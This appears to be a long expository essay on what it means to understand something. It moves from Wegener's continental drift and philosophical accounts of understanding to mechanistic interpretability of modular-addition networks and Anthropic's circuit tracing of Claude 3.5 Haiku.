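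The evidence came from the sea floor. In 1962 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that molten rock rises at ridges in the middle of the oceans, hardens into new floor and moves away on both sides, while old floor sinks into the Earth at deep trenches. This dealt with the puzzle of the Andes, because the Pacific floor slides beneath South America rather than the continent ploughing through it. It also explained why nobody could find very old ocean floor.

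A year later Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, two geophysicists at Cambridge, saw how to test the idea. Lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field occasionally reverses. If new sea floor keeps forming at a ridge, it should carry stripes magnetized in alternate directions, with the same pattern on either side. By 1966 ships had recorded strikingly symmetrical patterns. Geologists could also use the stripes to calculate how fast the sea floor was spreading, because they knew from dating lavas on land that the field last reversed about 780,000 years ago. If the matching boundary on the sea floor lies eight kilometres from a ridge on each side, each side has moved about a centimetre a year, and the two are separating at about two centimetres a year.

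A geologist of the late 1960s could therefore answer questions about speed, the ocean floor and the evidence for motion that Wegener could not. She would still have struggled to say exactly what drives the motion. Geologists now attribute much of it to the weight of old, cold sea floor, which drags the rest of the plate behind it as it sinks, so Holmes's answer also needed correcting.

### Three readings of defensibility

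Whether Wegener understood the Earth's surface depends partly on what a defence has to achieve. One possible standard is that he had to answer the critics he actually had. He did this well in 1915, when his main opponents believed in land bridges or a shrinking Earth, and much worse after a critic in Cambridge published a book in 1924. But it would be strange if the book's publication had reduced his understanding of the continents. The standard also favours anyone whose opponents are foolish or absent.

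A stricter requirement is to be able to answer any competent critic, including those one never meets. This comes close to Plato's demand for an account that survives every attempt to refute it. Nobody could meet this requirement just by having weak opponents, but what the critic knows has to be limited. If she may use everything anyone will ever discover, nobody in 1929 understood the continents, and perhaps nobody does now. A fairer critic would have only the evidence available at the time. Wegener could give her good answers about the ice and the fossils, but not about the force that moved the continents.

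The requirement might instead be to have good reasons, or justification, whether or not one can argue for them. This would be fairer to a shy or clumsy speaker, but good reasons of the wrong kind would satisfy it, such as the boy's reason for believing the wiring was faulty, which was that his father said so. Good reasons contribute to understanding only if at least some of them concern how the thing works.

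### Baumberger's conditions

In *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, Baumberger (2019) treats most of these matters as questions of degree. On his account, a person understands a subject by means of a theory only if she is sufficiently committed to the theory. How well she understands the subject depends on how well she grasps the theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified her commitment is. Like Khalifa and Kelp, he holds that context determines how much is enough.

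A person can be committed to a theory without believing it. A climate scientist knows that her model leaves things out, but she accepts it as good enough for certain predictions and explanations, and is ready to use it when a question arises. Without commitment, a person might understand the theory but would not understand the world through it. Baumberger (2011), in *Types of understanding*, gives the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things release. People can still learn the phlogiston theory today, but they cannot use it to understand fire.

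In the 2019 paper, Baumberger also discusses a harder case, taken from Daniel Wilkenfeld. Richard, a scientist, builds an entirely correct model of the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*. A deliberate cover-up then persuades him that the model is probably wrong, and he stops using it. Baumberger concludes that the explosion can be understood using Richard's model, but that Richard does not understand it.

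Grasping a theory means being able to use it, especially on cases that nobody has worked through for you. Someone with a weaker grasp may only be able to follow other people's applications and restate them in her own words. A theory fits the facts to the extent that the world it describes resembles the real one in the respects that matter for the purpose at hand. It can therefore contain serious errors and still provide some understanding.

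For Baumberger, justification takes more than having evidence. The theory should fit the evidence, be consistent both internally and with what else people know, and have virtues such as simplicity, precision and wide scope. The person should be able to judge for herself how well the theory meets these standards, and her way of judging should be reliable. Baumberger imagines two climate scientists who use the same model equally well. One relies on her colleagues' word that the model is sound, while the other can check this for herself. He thinks the second understands climate change better.

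Wegener meets some conditions for understanding better than others. Nobody doubts his commitment to the theory, and he applied it skilfully to fossils, mountains and climates. He was right that the continents once lay together and moved apart, but wrong about the ocean floor, the forces and the speed. Many independent matches gave him strong reasons for his theory, though the Greenland measurements were weak support. The objection from physics also weakened his justification by showing that the theory conflicted with a well-established part of science.

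Baumberger offers no formula for combining the scores and thinks there may not be one. This matters less than it seems to, because different questions depend on different parts of the theory. Wegener understood quite well why the continents match but very little about what moves them. A botanist in 1930 who wanted to know why the same extinct plants turn up in India and Australia needed his map of Pangaea and could ignore the forces. A surveyor who relied on his theory to predict where Greenland would be in a century would have been wrong by more than three kilometres.

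### Dellsén's argument that justification is unnecessary

Baumberger's 2011 paper was stricter. It held that a person who understands something must be able to justify her explanation by citing reasons. In *Understanding without Justification or Belief*, Dellsén denies that understanding requires any justification.

In one of Dellsén's cases, Alice, a pupil who has failed every assignment this year, meets geometry for the first time and works out a correct proof of Pythagoras's theorem by herself. Her record gives her good reason to think this attempt has failed too, so Dellsén says she is not justified in believing the proof. He thinks she clearly understands the theorem anyway. In another case, Bernie, a retired mechanic, reads in the newspaper that a con man is coming to town and that nobody should believe him. When the con man's car breaks down outside Bernie's house, the con man truthfully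 describes what it did, and Bernie correctly concludes that the timing belt has snapped. Bernie should not trust the description, but according to Dellsén he understands what is wrong with the car.

Dellsén neatly explains both cases by noting that Alice's marks are no part of why the theorem is true, nor is the con man's character part of why the car stopped. Evidence of this kind can remove a person's justification without affecting her grasp of how one thing depends on another. Anyone can build more examples by adding evidence that should make a person doubt her explanation but has nothing to do with the thing explained.

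Some of the resistance to Wegener was like this. He had a doctorate in astronomy and worked as a meteorologist, so a geologist could reasonably tell him that outsiders who try to overturn a science are usually wrong. That might have been a good reason for Wegener to doubt himself, but it wasn't evidence about the continents. If Dellsén is right, Wegener could have ignored the objection without understanding the continents any less.

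Jeffreys, by contrast, objected to the explanation itself. Wegener's theory had continents ploughing through the ocean floor, so if no force could drive them through it, the theory misdescribed how the Earth works. Wegener could not dismiss this objection as irrelevant to what he was explaining. So even if Dellsén is right about Alice and Bernie, his argument excuses a person only from answering criticism of herself and her sources, and she still has to answer criticism of her explanation.

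Belkoniene (2022), in *The rational dimension of understanding*, also thinks Dellsén is wrong about Bernie. He imagines that a brain lesion causes Sam, in another room, to believe for no reason that a glass has just broken in the kitchen. By coincidence, a glass has just broken there, and Sam knows exactly why glasses break when they fall. Belkoniene says Sam does not understand why this glass broke, because he has no reason to think there is anything to explain. Bernie seems to be in the same position, since he has only the con man's word for what the car did. Bernie looks better because he is so good at explaining breakdowns that we forget to ask whether he has any reason to think this one happened as described.

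In another of Belkoniene's examples, adapted from Khalifa, a fireman inspects a burned house. The embers suggest a faulty breaker box, but he knows from experience that a shorted grounding wire often leaves the same signs. He could run tests to find out which it was, but he would rather go home, so he picks the breaker box and happens to be right. Belkoniene denies that he understands the fire, because as far as the fireman can tell, he is right only by luck. This seems correct, and it supports the case that Wegener had understanding, because Wegener knew the rival explanations of the fossils and had arguments against them, so he was not guessing that the continents had moved.

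Alice is a harder case for Belkoniene. If she sees that every step of her proof follows from the one before, it is difficult to deny that she understands the theorem. But she also seems to have a good reason to accept it, whatever her marks were. The example may show only that people can have better reasons than they think they have.

To argue that understanding does not require belief, Dellsén imagines Carrie, a physicist in a world where string theory is true. She uses the theory brilliantly to explain physical phenomena, but she doubts its methods and does not believe it is even approximately true. Dellsén thinks she understands these phenomena, because accepting the theory for the purpose of explaining them is enough. *Understanding without Justification and Belief?* (2017) objects that nobody could then infer any claim about the world from what she understands. Belkoniene asks whether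 Carrie, if she accepts the theory only while she is working, stops understanding nature when she stops work.

Baumberger's version of acceptance can meet this second difficulty, because it is a disposition to use a theory when a question arises, and that disposition lasts through the evening. A botanist of 1930 might likewise have used Pangaea to explain where fossil plants occur while doubting that continents could move. Her doubt would not have undermined her grasp of the explanation. But if a colleague had proposed land bridges instead, she would have needed to say why she preferred drift, and its usefulness to her would have been a weak reason.

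### The expert who cannot find the words

The demand for a defence seems unfair to people who are skilled but inarticulate. A quarryman may be able to look at a broken rock face and point to where a seam of slate will reappear on the other side, even in a quarry he has never seen, but be unable to say why it reappears there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Grimm allows for inarticulate understanding of this sort. As Baumberger describes the view, Grimm distinguishes a minimal understanding, which young children and higher animals can have, from a reflective kind that requires being able to say how things depend on one another.

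This suggests that arguing is a separate skill, which some people have in addition to understanding. The best reply is that a defence, like an explanation, need not be in words. If a visitor insists that the seam has run out, the quarryman can dig on the far side of the break and find it. If the visitor calls that luck, the quarryman can find it again where the rock has slipped the other way. He has then answered two objections with evidence he chose himself.

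The reply has limits, because the quarryman must respond to the particular objection. Suppose the visitor suggests that the quarryman has noticed only that slate always reappears lower down. The quarryman then has to pick a place where that rule and his own idea lead to different results. Someone who can do this evidently sees what the position of the slate depends on. If the quarryman can only go on pointing, he has a reliable skill, like that of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, but it is doubtful that he understands the rock.

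Answering objections can also improve the understanding itself. Anyone trying to resolve the puzzle about the Andes would have had to think harder about what happens where a continent meets the ocean floor, the weakest part of Wegener's theory.

### The debater who wins without understanding

A barrister in the 1920s who had memorized Jeffreys's figures could have beaten Wegener in a public debate without being able to recognize a rock scratched by a glacier. Being able to defend a position therefore seems to have little to do with understanding the subject. The history of the debate strengthens this objection, because the opponents of drift were winning the argument for a generation even though they were wrong.

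Part of the answer is that the three-part account doesn't treat a successful defence as sufficient for understanding. The barrister has one powerful objection and no explanation of her own, so she fails the other two parts. But if someone can meet the defensibility requirement so easily, it may not be worth including.

A better answer is that she has not satisfied it. Persuading an audience is different from answering a competent critic, who can choose the questions. The critic could ask the barrister how ice reached India, or why *Mesosaurus* lived on two continents and nowhere else. She might have memorized replies to these too, but the critic can then ask what the replies imply for coal in Europe, and sooner or later she will need to work out an answer she hasn't memorized.

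By this standard, the leading critics of drift did not do especially well either. Jeffreys knew far more physics than Wegener, but his explanation of the ice and the fossils was not as good. He went on rejecting drift until his death in 1989, long after the evidence from the sea floor had persuaded almost everyone else.

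## A small network trained on modular addition: how far a whole model can be explained

Researchers can rerun a trained network with any part removed, which Wegener could not do with the forces that shaped the Earth. Even so, they have come close to explaining a whole model only when it was tiny and did one simple thing. The standard example is a network that adds two numbers in modular arithmetic.

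### Adding on a circle

Modular addition works like counting hours on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again at twelve. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then return to 0, so 50 + 80 is 130 − 113, or 17.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to do modular addition. The network had a little over 200,000 weights, and its training examples covered 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After about 1,400 passes through the examples, it had memorized them but still did badly on the other pairs. After roughly 10,000 passes, it quite suddenly began to get the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

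Memorized answers don't help with new sums, so the network must have learned a general procedure. Nobody had programmed that procedure, and Nanda and colleagues worked it out from the network's weights.

According to their explanation, the network first turns each number into a position on a circle. On the simplest such circle, the 113 numbers stand in order, about 3.19 degrees apart, so 50 is at 159.3 degrees and 80 is at 254.9 degrees. These angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17.

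The network uses several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On a circle of frequency *k*, each number is *k* steps further round than the number before it. In the network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely, the frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding the angles of the two input numbers gives the position of the right answer on every circle.

The network stores a position as two co-ordinates, the cosine and sine of an angle. For a number *a*, the angle is *wa*, where *w* = 2πk/113. To find the position of *a* + *b*, the network can use a rule from school trigonometry:

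cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar rule gives the sine. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the middle of the network computes these products. The last step scores each candidate answer *c* as cos(w(a + b − c)) at each frequency and adds up the scores. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest possible score at every frequency.

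### Why the network needs several frequencies

Suppose the network used only the simplest circle. For 50 + 80, the right answer, 17, would score 1, and 18 would score 0.998. The numbers inside a trained network are never exact, so a tiny error could put 18 ahead.

Frequency 14 separates these two much better, since 18 scores only 0.712. But eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of a full turn, so numbers that differ by eight are neighbours on this circle, and 25 scores 0.998. Every frequency puts some wrong answer right next to the correct one, but which wrong answer depends on the frequency. The table shows the scores of four candidates when all five frequencies count equally, which is only roughly true of the real network.

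| Frequency *k* | 17 | 18 | 25 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 33, each sixteen away from 17, with scores of 2.6. The right answer now leads by 2.4, up from less than 0.002 with one frequency.

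### The ablation evidence

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's weights and activity rose and fell in regular waves. Only six of 56 possible frequencies were at all strong in the weights that turn numbers into positions, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. A sum of cosines at those five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores across all input pairs and candidate answers.

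A pattern like this is not enough to show how a system works, as the tuning curves of the 6502 showed, so Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores significantly increased the network's error. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70 per cent. What they removed was apparently noise or left over from memorizing.

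Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. When the researchers replaced these neurons' real activity with the formulas, the error rose by only 3 per cent and the network got just as many answers right.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, which varied from network to network. Removing these frequencies made each network perform worse than random guessing, while removing everything else improved its performance. The explanation therefore applies beyond the first network, although we can't use it to predict which frequencies a new network will learn.

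The explanation also showed what had happened during grokking. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from copies of the network saved during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, this increasingly damaged the answers on the training examples, even though the intact network did equally well on them throughout. The network had therefore been developing the general procedure long before its performance on new sums improved. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, then removed the memorized answers, which needed larger weights.

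*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says researchers have demonstrated such measures of progress most completely in grokking, but that they usually derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues likewise say they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

### A second procedure

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can add in a different way. They gave the name "Clock" to the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described. The Clock has to multiply co-ordinates, and they thought this multiplication relied on attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each input contributes. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, and in one of them they fixed attention so that both numbers always contributed equally. That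 network still learned to add.

Zhong and colleagues called this network's procedure the Pizza. The network averages the two inputs' positions on the circle, which gives a point inside the circle, halfway between them. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 5 lies towards the 3, and so does the point halfway between 2 and 4. Both pairs add up to 6. The point halfway between 7 and 11 lies towards the 9, on the same line through the centre, and 7 + 11 is also 6 on a clock. The network can therefore read the answer from the line on which the halfway point falls. This requires only taking absolute values, not multiplying the inputs, and absolute values are easy to compute with neurons that replace negative numbers with zero.

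The Pizza, unlike the Clock, works poorly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the clock face. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre of the face, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't be used to tell a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The Pizza's score for a candidate answer is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for such pairs.

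Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the network with fixed attention. When they left it only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed when the two numbers were a particular distance apart. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention got 100 per cent right with three circles. On single circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the fixed-attention network's output scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

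### The unexplained neurons

Both accounts described what went into the layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had only run every possible input and recorded the outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the neurons compute their outputs in Pizza networks.

A standard way to estimate the area under a curve is to cover it with thin rectangles and add up their areas. Yip and colleagues showed that each neuron in effect contributes one rectangle. The shape of the curve depends on the two inputs and the candidate answer, and the exact area under it is two-thirds of cos(w(a + b − c)), the cosine needed to score that answer. Because a few hundred neurons supply rectangles of suitable widths and heights, their total area comes close to this value.

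In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum differed from the exact area by 3 to 5 per cent on average. They also worked out limits on the error from the weights, without running every input. These limits were much looser, between 48 and 70 per cent, which they say is because they do not fully understand how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, practically every neuron had the matching input and output frequencies that their explanation requires.

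### Attempts to unify the procedures

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the differences between these accounts are superficial. They compare all the known procedures to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

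The theorem does not strictly apply to 113, which is prime, but McCracken and colleagues think networks do something close to it. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer belongs to every set. In the table above, frequency 14 leaves 17, 25 and 33 as candidates, frequency 35 rules out 25, and frequency 52 rules out 33. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same general plan. McCracken and colleagues found signs of this plan in transformers and simpler networks of one to four layers. They also correctly predicted that the number of frequencies would grow with the logarithm of the modulus, so a much larger modulus needs only a few more.

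Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, supposedly a Clock and a Pizza, and examined the inputs to their neurons. In a Clock, the combined positions should lie on the edge of a circle, but in both networks they filled a disc, as the Pizza's halfway points do. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

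This is strong evidence about the first half of the calculation, because it comes partly from the same files that Zhong and colleagues used. But the final scores of their two networks depended differently on the distance between the inputs, so the networks are not alike in every respect. The two Montreal papers also share most of their authors. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a paper on modular multiplication, credits the 2025 work with unifying the known procedures but still presents the Clock and the Pizza as two solutions to the same task.

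*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers what it calls a full mechanistic interpretation of a simpler network without attention. It says earlier work had not fully explained how the neurons combine. In its account, each neuron responds to one frequency and gives a noisy signal. The peaks of the neurons for each frequency are spread evenly round the circle, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds their signals.

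He and colleagues also explain where the frequencies come from. At the start of training, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned grows fastest and comes to dominate. Their proofs mainly cover neurons that square their inputs, while their experiments use ordinary neurons.

By 2026, researchers broadly agree that these networks place numbers on circles, use waves of particular frequencies, and add the waves so that they reinforce one another at the right answer. They still disagree about how the network combines the two inputs. Nanda and colleagues thought that attention did some of the multiplying before the neurons, whereas the Montreal group finds that the neurons mostly receive plain sums. Much of the 2023 evidence cannot settle this, because the Pizza algorithm also produces cos(w(a + b)) after the neurons'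 computation. The ablations therefore support the later steps of the original explanation better than the middle ones.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation in this field as model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. This definition helps to show what these papers achieved.

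A model-level explanation covers the network, not the software around it. If a chatbot passes sums to a separate calculator program, an explanation of how it gets them right covers the whole system, and much of that explanation is about software outside the network.

An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, whereas other explanations may use convenient fictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a non-ontic explanation is the one Vikrant Varma and colleagues gave for grokking in 2023. It describes a competition between a memorizing circuit and a general one that is more efficient, meaning that it needs smaller weights to do equally well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that this account correctly predicted new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses its general procedure. But efficiency is a quantity the researchers proposed, and nobody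 can point to it in the network. An explanation can therefore be very useful without being ontic.

A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from cause to effect step by step, with no unexplained gaps. Identifying a correlation or a purpose is not enough. Saying that the heart is for pumping blood does not explain how it pumps. An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. For example, if removing frequency 14 had made no difference to the network, Nanda and colleagues would have had to give up part of their explanation.

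Their explanation was model-level and falsifiable, and the frequencies are present in the weights. It met the causal-mechanistic requirement less well because it left a gap in explaining the neurons. Yip and colleagues closed that gap in networks with fixed attention. Whether their solution also applies to the original network depends partly on how the dispute over the Clock is resolved.

The definition is about explanations, while the three-part account is about people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect the two by saying that someone understands a phenomenon when she grasps an accurate explanation of it. The closest match is between their causal-mechanistic requirement and systematic grasp, since both require the steps between the parts and the result. But their definition does not require much coverage, because a good account of a single neuron could satisfy all four conditions and leave the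 rest of the network unexplained. Falsifiability is also weaker than defensibility. It requires only that a test could count against the explanation, and someone can repeat a falsifiable explanation without being able to answer any objections to it.

The definition is stricter about truth than the three-part account, which leaves open how far an explanation may idealize. An ontic explanation has to describe what is actually in the network, which is a sensible demand in a field that also uses surrogate models.

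### Whether a network has only one explanation

A network's answers don't determine how it reaches them. A printed table of all 12,769 sums would give the same answers without using circles. The network also answered its training examples correctly in two ways, first from memory and later by a general procedure.

More detailed measurements of the output can also mislead. Yip and colleagues compared the full scores of a Pizza network with both formulas, and the Clock formula fitted better, accounting for 98 per cent of the variation against 86 per cent for the Pizza formula. Someone who looked only at the scores would have named the wrong procedure. The Clock formula fits better because most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. This response adds to the right answer's score where the Pizza is weakest, when the two inputs are nearly opposite, so the final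 scores look like a Clock's.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activity at each layer. They argue that every network has a single ideal explanation in this second sense, which researchers can approach more or less closely.

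The addition networks support part of this claim. Requiring an explanation to match a network's internal activity rules out the printed table and gives researchers a way to settle the dispute over the Clock. When the Clock and the Pizza differ on what reaches the neurons in a particular network, at most one of them can be right about that network.

But other explanations of the same network can all be correct because they describe it at different levels, as binary addition and transistors do for the 6502. The plan based on remainders describes what each frequency contributes, and the rectangles show how the neurons produce that contribution, so neither replaces the other. If there is one ideal explanation, it must therefore either include several levels or belong to only one.

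Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a person depends on the concepts she already has and what she wants to do. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision. Someone who wants to know why the network gets sums right can treat each neuron as a pure wave. Someone who needs a guarantee that it will never make a mistake has to account for the small deviations from these waves. There may be one set of facts about what the network computes, but no single summary of them will suit everybody.

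### How well anyone understands the network

The explanation of the addition network is unusually comprehensive. It covers all 12,769 sums, and researchers have checked it on every one. It also lets a person predict what would happen under changed conditions. In the example, removing frequency 52 would lower the score for 17 by 1 point and raise the score for 33 by 0.65, because that frequency had been counting against 33. The lead of 17 over 33 would shrink from 2.4 to about 0.8.

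McCracken and colleagues do not know how many neurons a network needs for each frequency. They also found that adding a layer to a simple network, or letting it learn its own positions for the numbers, sharply reduces how many frequencies it uses, but they cannot explain why. These questions are mostly about how networks of this kind turn out, so they matter less to someone who wants to understand one finished network.

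A researcher can also have a good systematic grasp of the network. She can follow the two numbers onto the circles, see how their halfway point or combined angle gives the sum, and see why several frequencies together pick out one answer. Her grasp would have been weaker in 2023, when the neurons in the middle were still a black box.

The explanation has held up only partly under criticism. Nanda and colleagues could answer a sceptic who thought the circles were an accident, because removing them ruined the network's performance and removing everything else did not. They had no answer to the Pizza algorithm, which nobody had yet proposed. Like Wegener's theory, their explanation has kept its main claim while others have revised the mechanism. A researcher today can defend the circles and the frequencies against almost any critic, but she should be much more cautious about how the network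 combines its inputs.

### Why the success may not carry over to large models

Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the network was small and did one task with a single circuit. Larger models have more and bigger circuits, and they also do much harder things.

Researchers knew exactly what the addition network was supposed to do. Mathematicians had understood modular addition for centuries, and the tools for finding waves in data already existed. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a language model should do when someone asks for advice about a job offer. Researchers could also test every input to the addition network, whereas a language model can receive more texts than anyone could test.

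Even with these advantages, several teams needed years to do this work, and they still disagree about one of the steps. Because questions remain open even in such a well-understood task, McCracken and colleagues conclude that there is "an urgent need for new interpretability tools".

The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza also affects how much explaining one model helps researchers explain the next. If similar networks trained on the same task learn unrelated procedures, researchers may have to start again with every model, and a large model could contain several procedures for a single task. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard their results as evidence against such unrelated procedures, since all their networks shared one family of shapes. They acknowledge that they have shown this only for modular addition.

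Larger models show some signs of reusing machinery. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This is encouraging, because researchers who have explained the mechanism once can apply the explanation to many questions. But someone reasoning from the small network might have expected a separate circle of twelve for the months, which the model does not use. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* also warns that phrases such as "the addition circuit" conceal something important.

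Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the general procedures that networks learn, an assumption they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They think that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if this assumption is false. The addition network is weak evidence for it, because the network's procedure turned out to consist of trigonometry that people already knew.

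## Claude 3.5 Haiku: partial explanations of a large language model

Nobody can check an explanation of a large language model on every possible input, as researchers did with the addition network. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published more modest explanations. They took one prompt at a time and traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024, arrived at its next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to rhymes, sums, medical questions and other tasks.

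### A surrogate built from features

Like other transformers, Claude 3.5 Haiku works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In each layer, attention copies information from some positions in the text to others, and neurons then process the information at each position. The neurons are hard to interpret because each one typically responds to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many of them.

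Lindsey and colleagues used a surrogate in which 30 million features replace the neurons. They trained it to reduce the difference between the features' combined output and that of the real neurons, with a penalty for having many features active at once. An average of 235 features are active for each token, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a particular word, a sentiment, or a step in an argument. The researchers labelled features by reading passages in which they were active.

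For each prompt, the researchers then drew what they call an attribution graph. Most of its points are active features, and an arrow between two features represents how strongly the first drives the second. The strength of the arrow is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the weight that connects the two. If a Texas feature had an activity of 2, and a weight of 1.5 connected it to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the arrow would contribute 3. The contributions that reach a feature add up, and the feature becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the points and arrows that have little influence on the answer. This typically removes nine-tenths of the points and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. The researchers then group related features by hand.

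The surrogate never matches the neurons exactly. For each prompt, the researchers add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to supply whatever the features missed, and they copy the attention patterns from the real model. These corrections guarantee that the surrogate gives the same output as Claude on that prompt, so the match is no evidence for the graph. The surrogate could still reach the output by different steps than Claude does, so the researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on Claude itself.

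In one test, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Claude correctly answered "Austin". It might have memorized a similar sentence, or first worked out that the state was Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas drive features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut directly from Dallas to "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The answer changed to "Sacramento", which a memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not explain.

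### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They expected Claude, which produces one word at a time, to improvise until the end of the second line and only then find a word that rhymed. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had produced any of the second line. The end of the first line activates features for its sound, which activate features for words that would complete the rhyme. The "rabbit" features then influence the second line well before its last word. They promote features that are usually active just before comparisons, and this helps produce the word "like", which introduces a comparison with a rabbit.

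When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This affected the ending only when they did it at the line break, which is hard to explain if Claude chooses the rhyme at the last moment.

In a wider test, the researchers injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Claude's own second line ended in "night", but when they injected "green", it became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". When they injected "rabbit" into another poem, the line ended with "a timid hare". The features may therefore carry some of the word's meaning as well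 as its spelling.

These results are strong evidence that activity at the line break can determine how Claude builds the next line, but weaker evidence about how often Claude plans when researchers don't intervene. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may have improvised, or the surrogate may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

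### Adding 36 and 59

Claude also answers "95" when asked to add 36 and 59. To see how, Ameisen and colleagues gave it all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. Some features respond to numbers of roughly a certain size, and others to numbers with a certain last digit.

In the graph for 36 + 59, these features form separate pathways. One estimates the total by combining something near 36 with something near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another handles only the last digits, and a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 promotes answers ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers compare the features that respond to particular pairs of digits to a lookup table, like the table of small sums people learn at school.

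The model needs this intermediate step because a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active only if the total is high enough. Suppose a single feature had to become active whenever two digits make 5. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both have to pass the threshold. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four digits, so their combined total is the same. At least one of them must therefore also pass the threshold, although neither makes 5. To avoid this error, other features have to pick out particular pairs of digits first.

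The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the pathway for last digits weakened and the estimate of the total barely changed. Claude then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they instead suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Claude answered 91, although 6 + 6 would have given 92. So the remaining digit taking the place of the missing one can't explain both answers. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact wrong answers.

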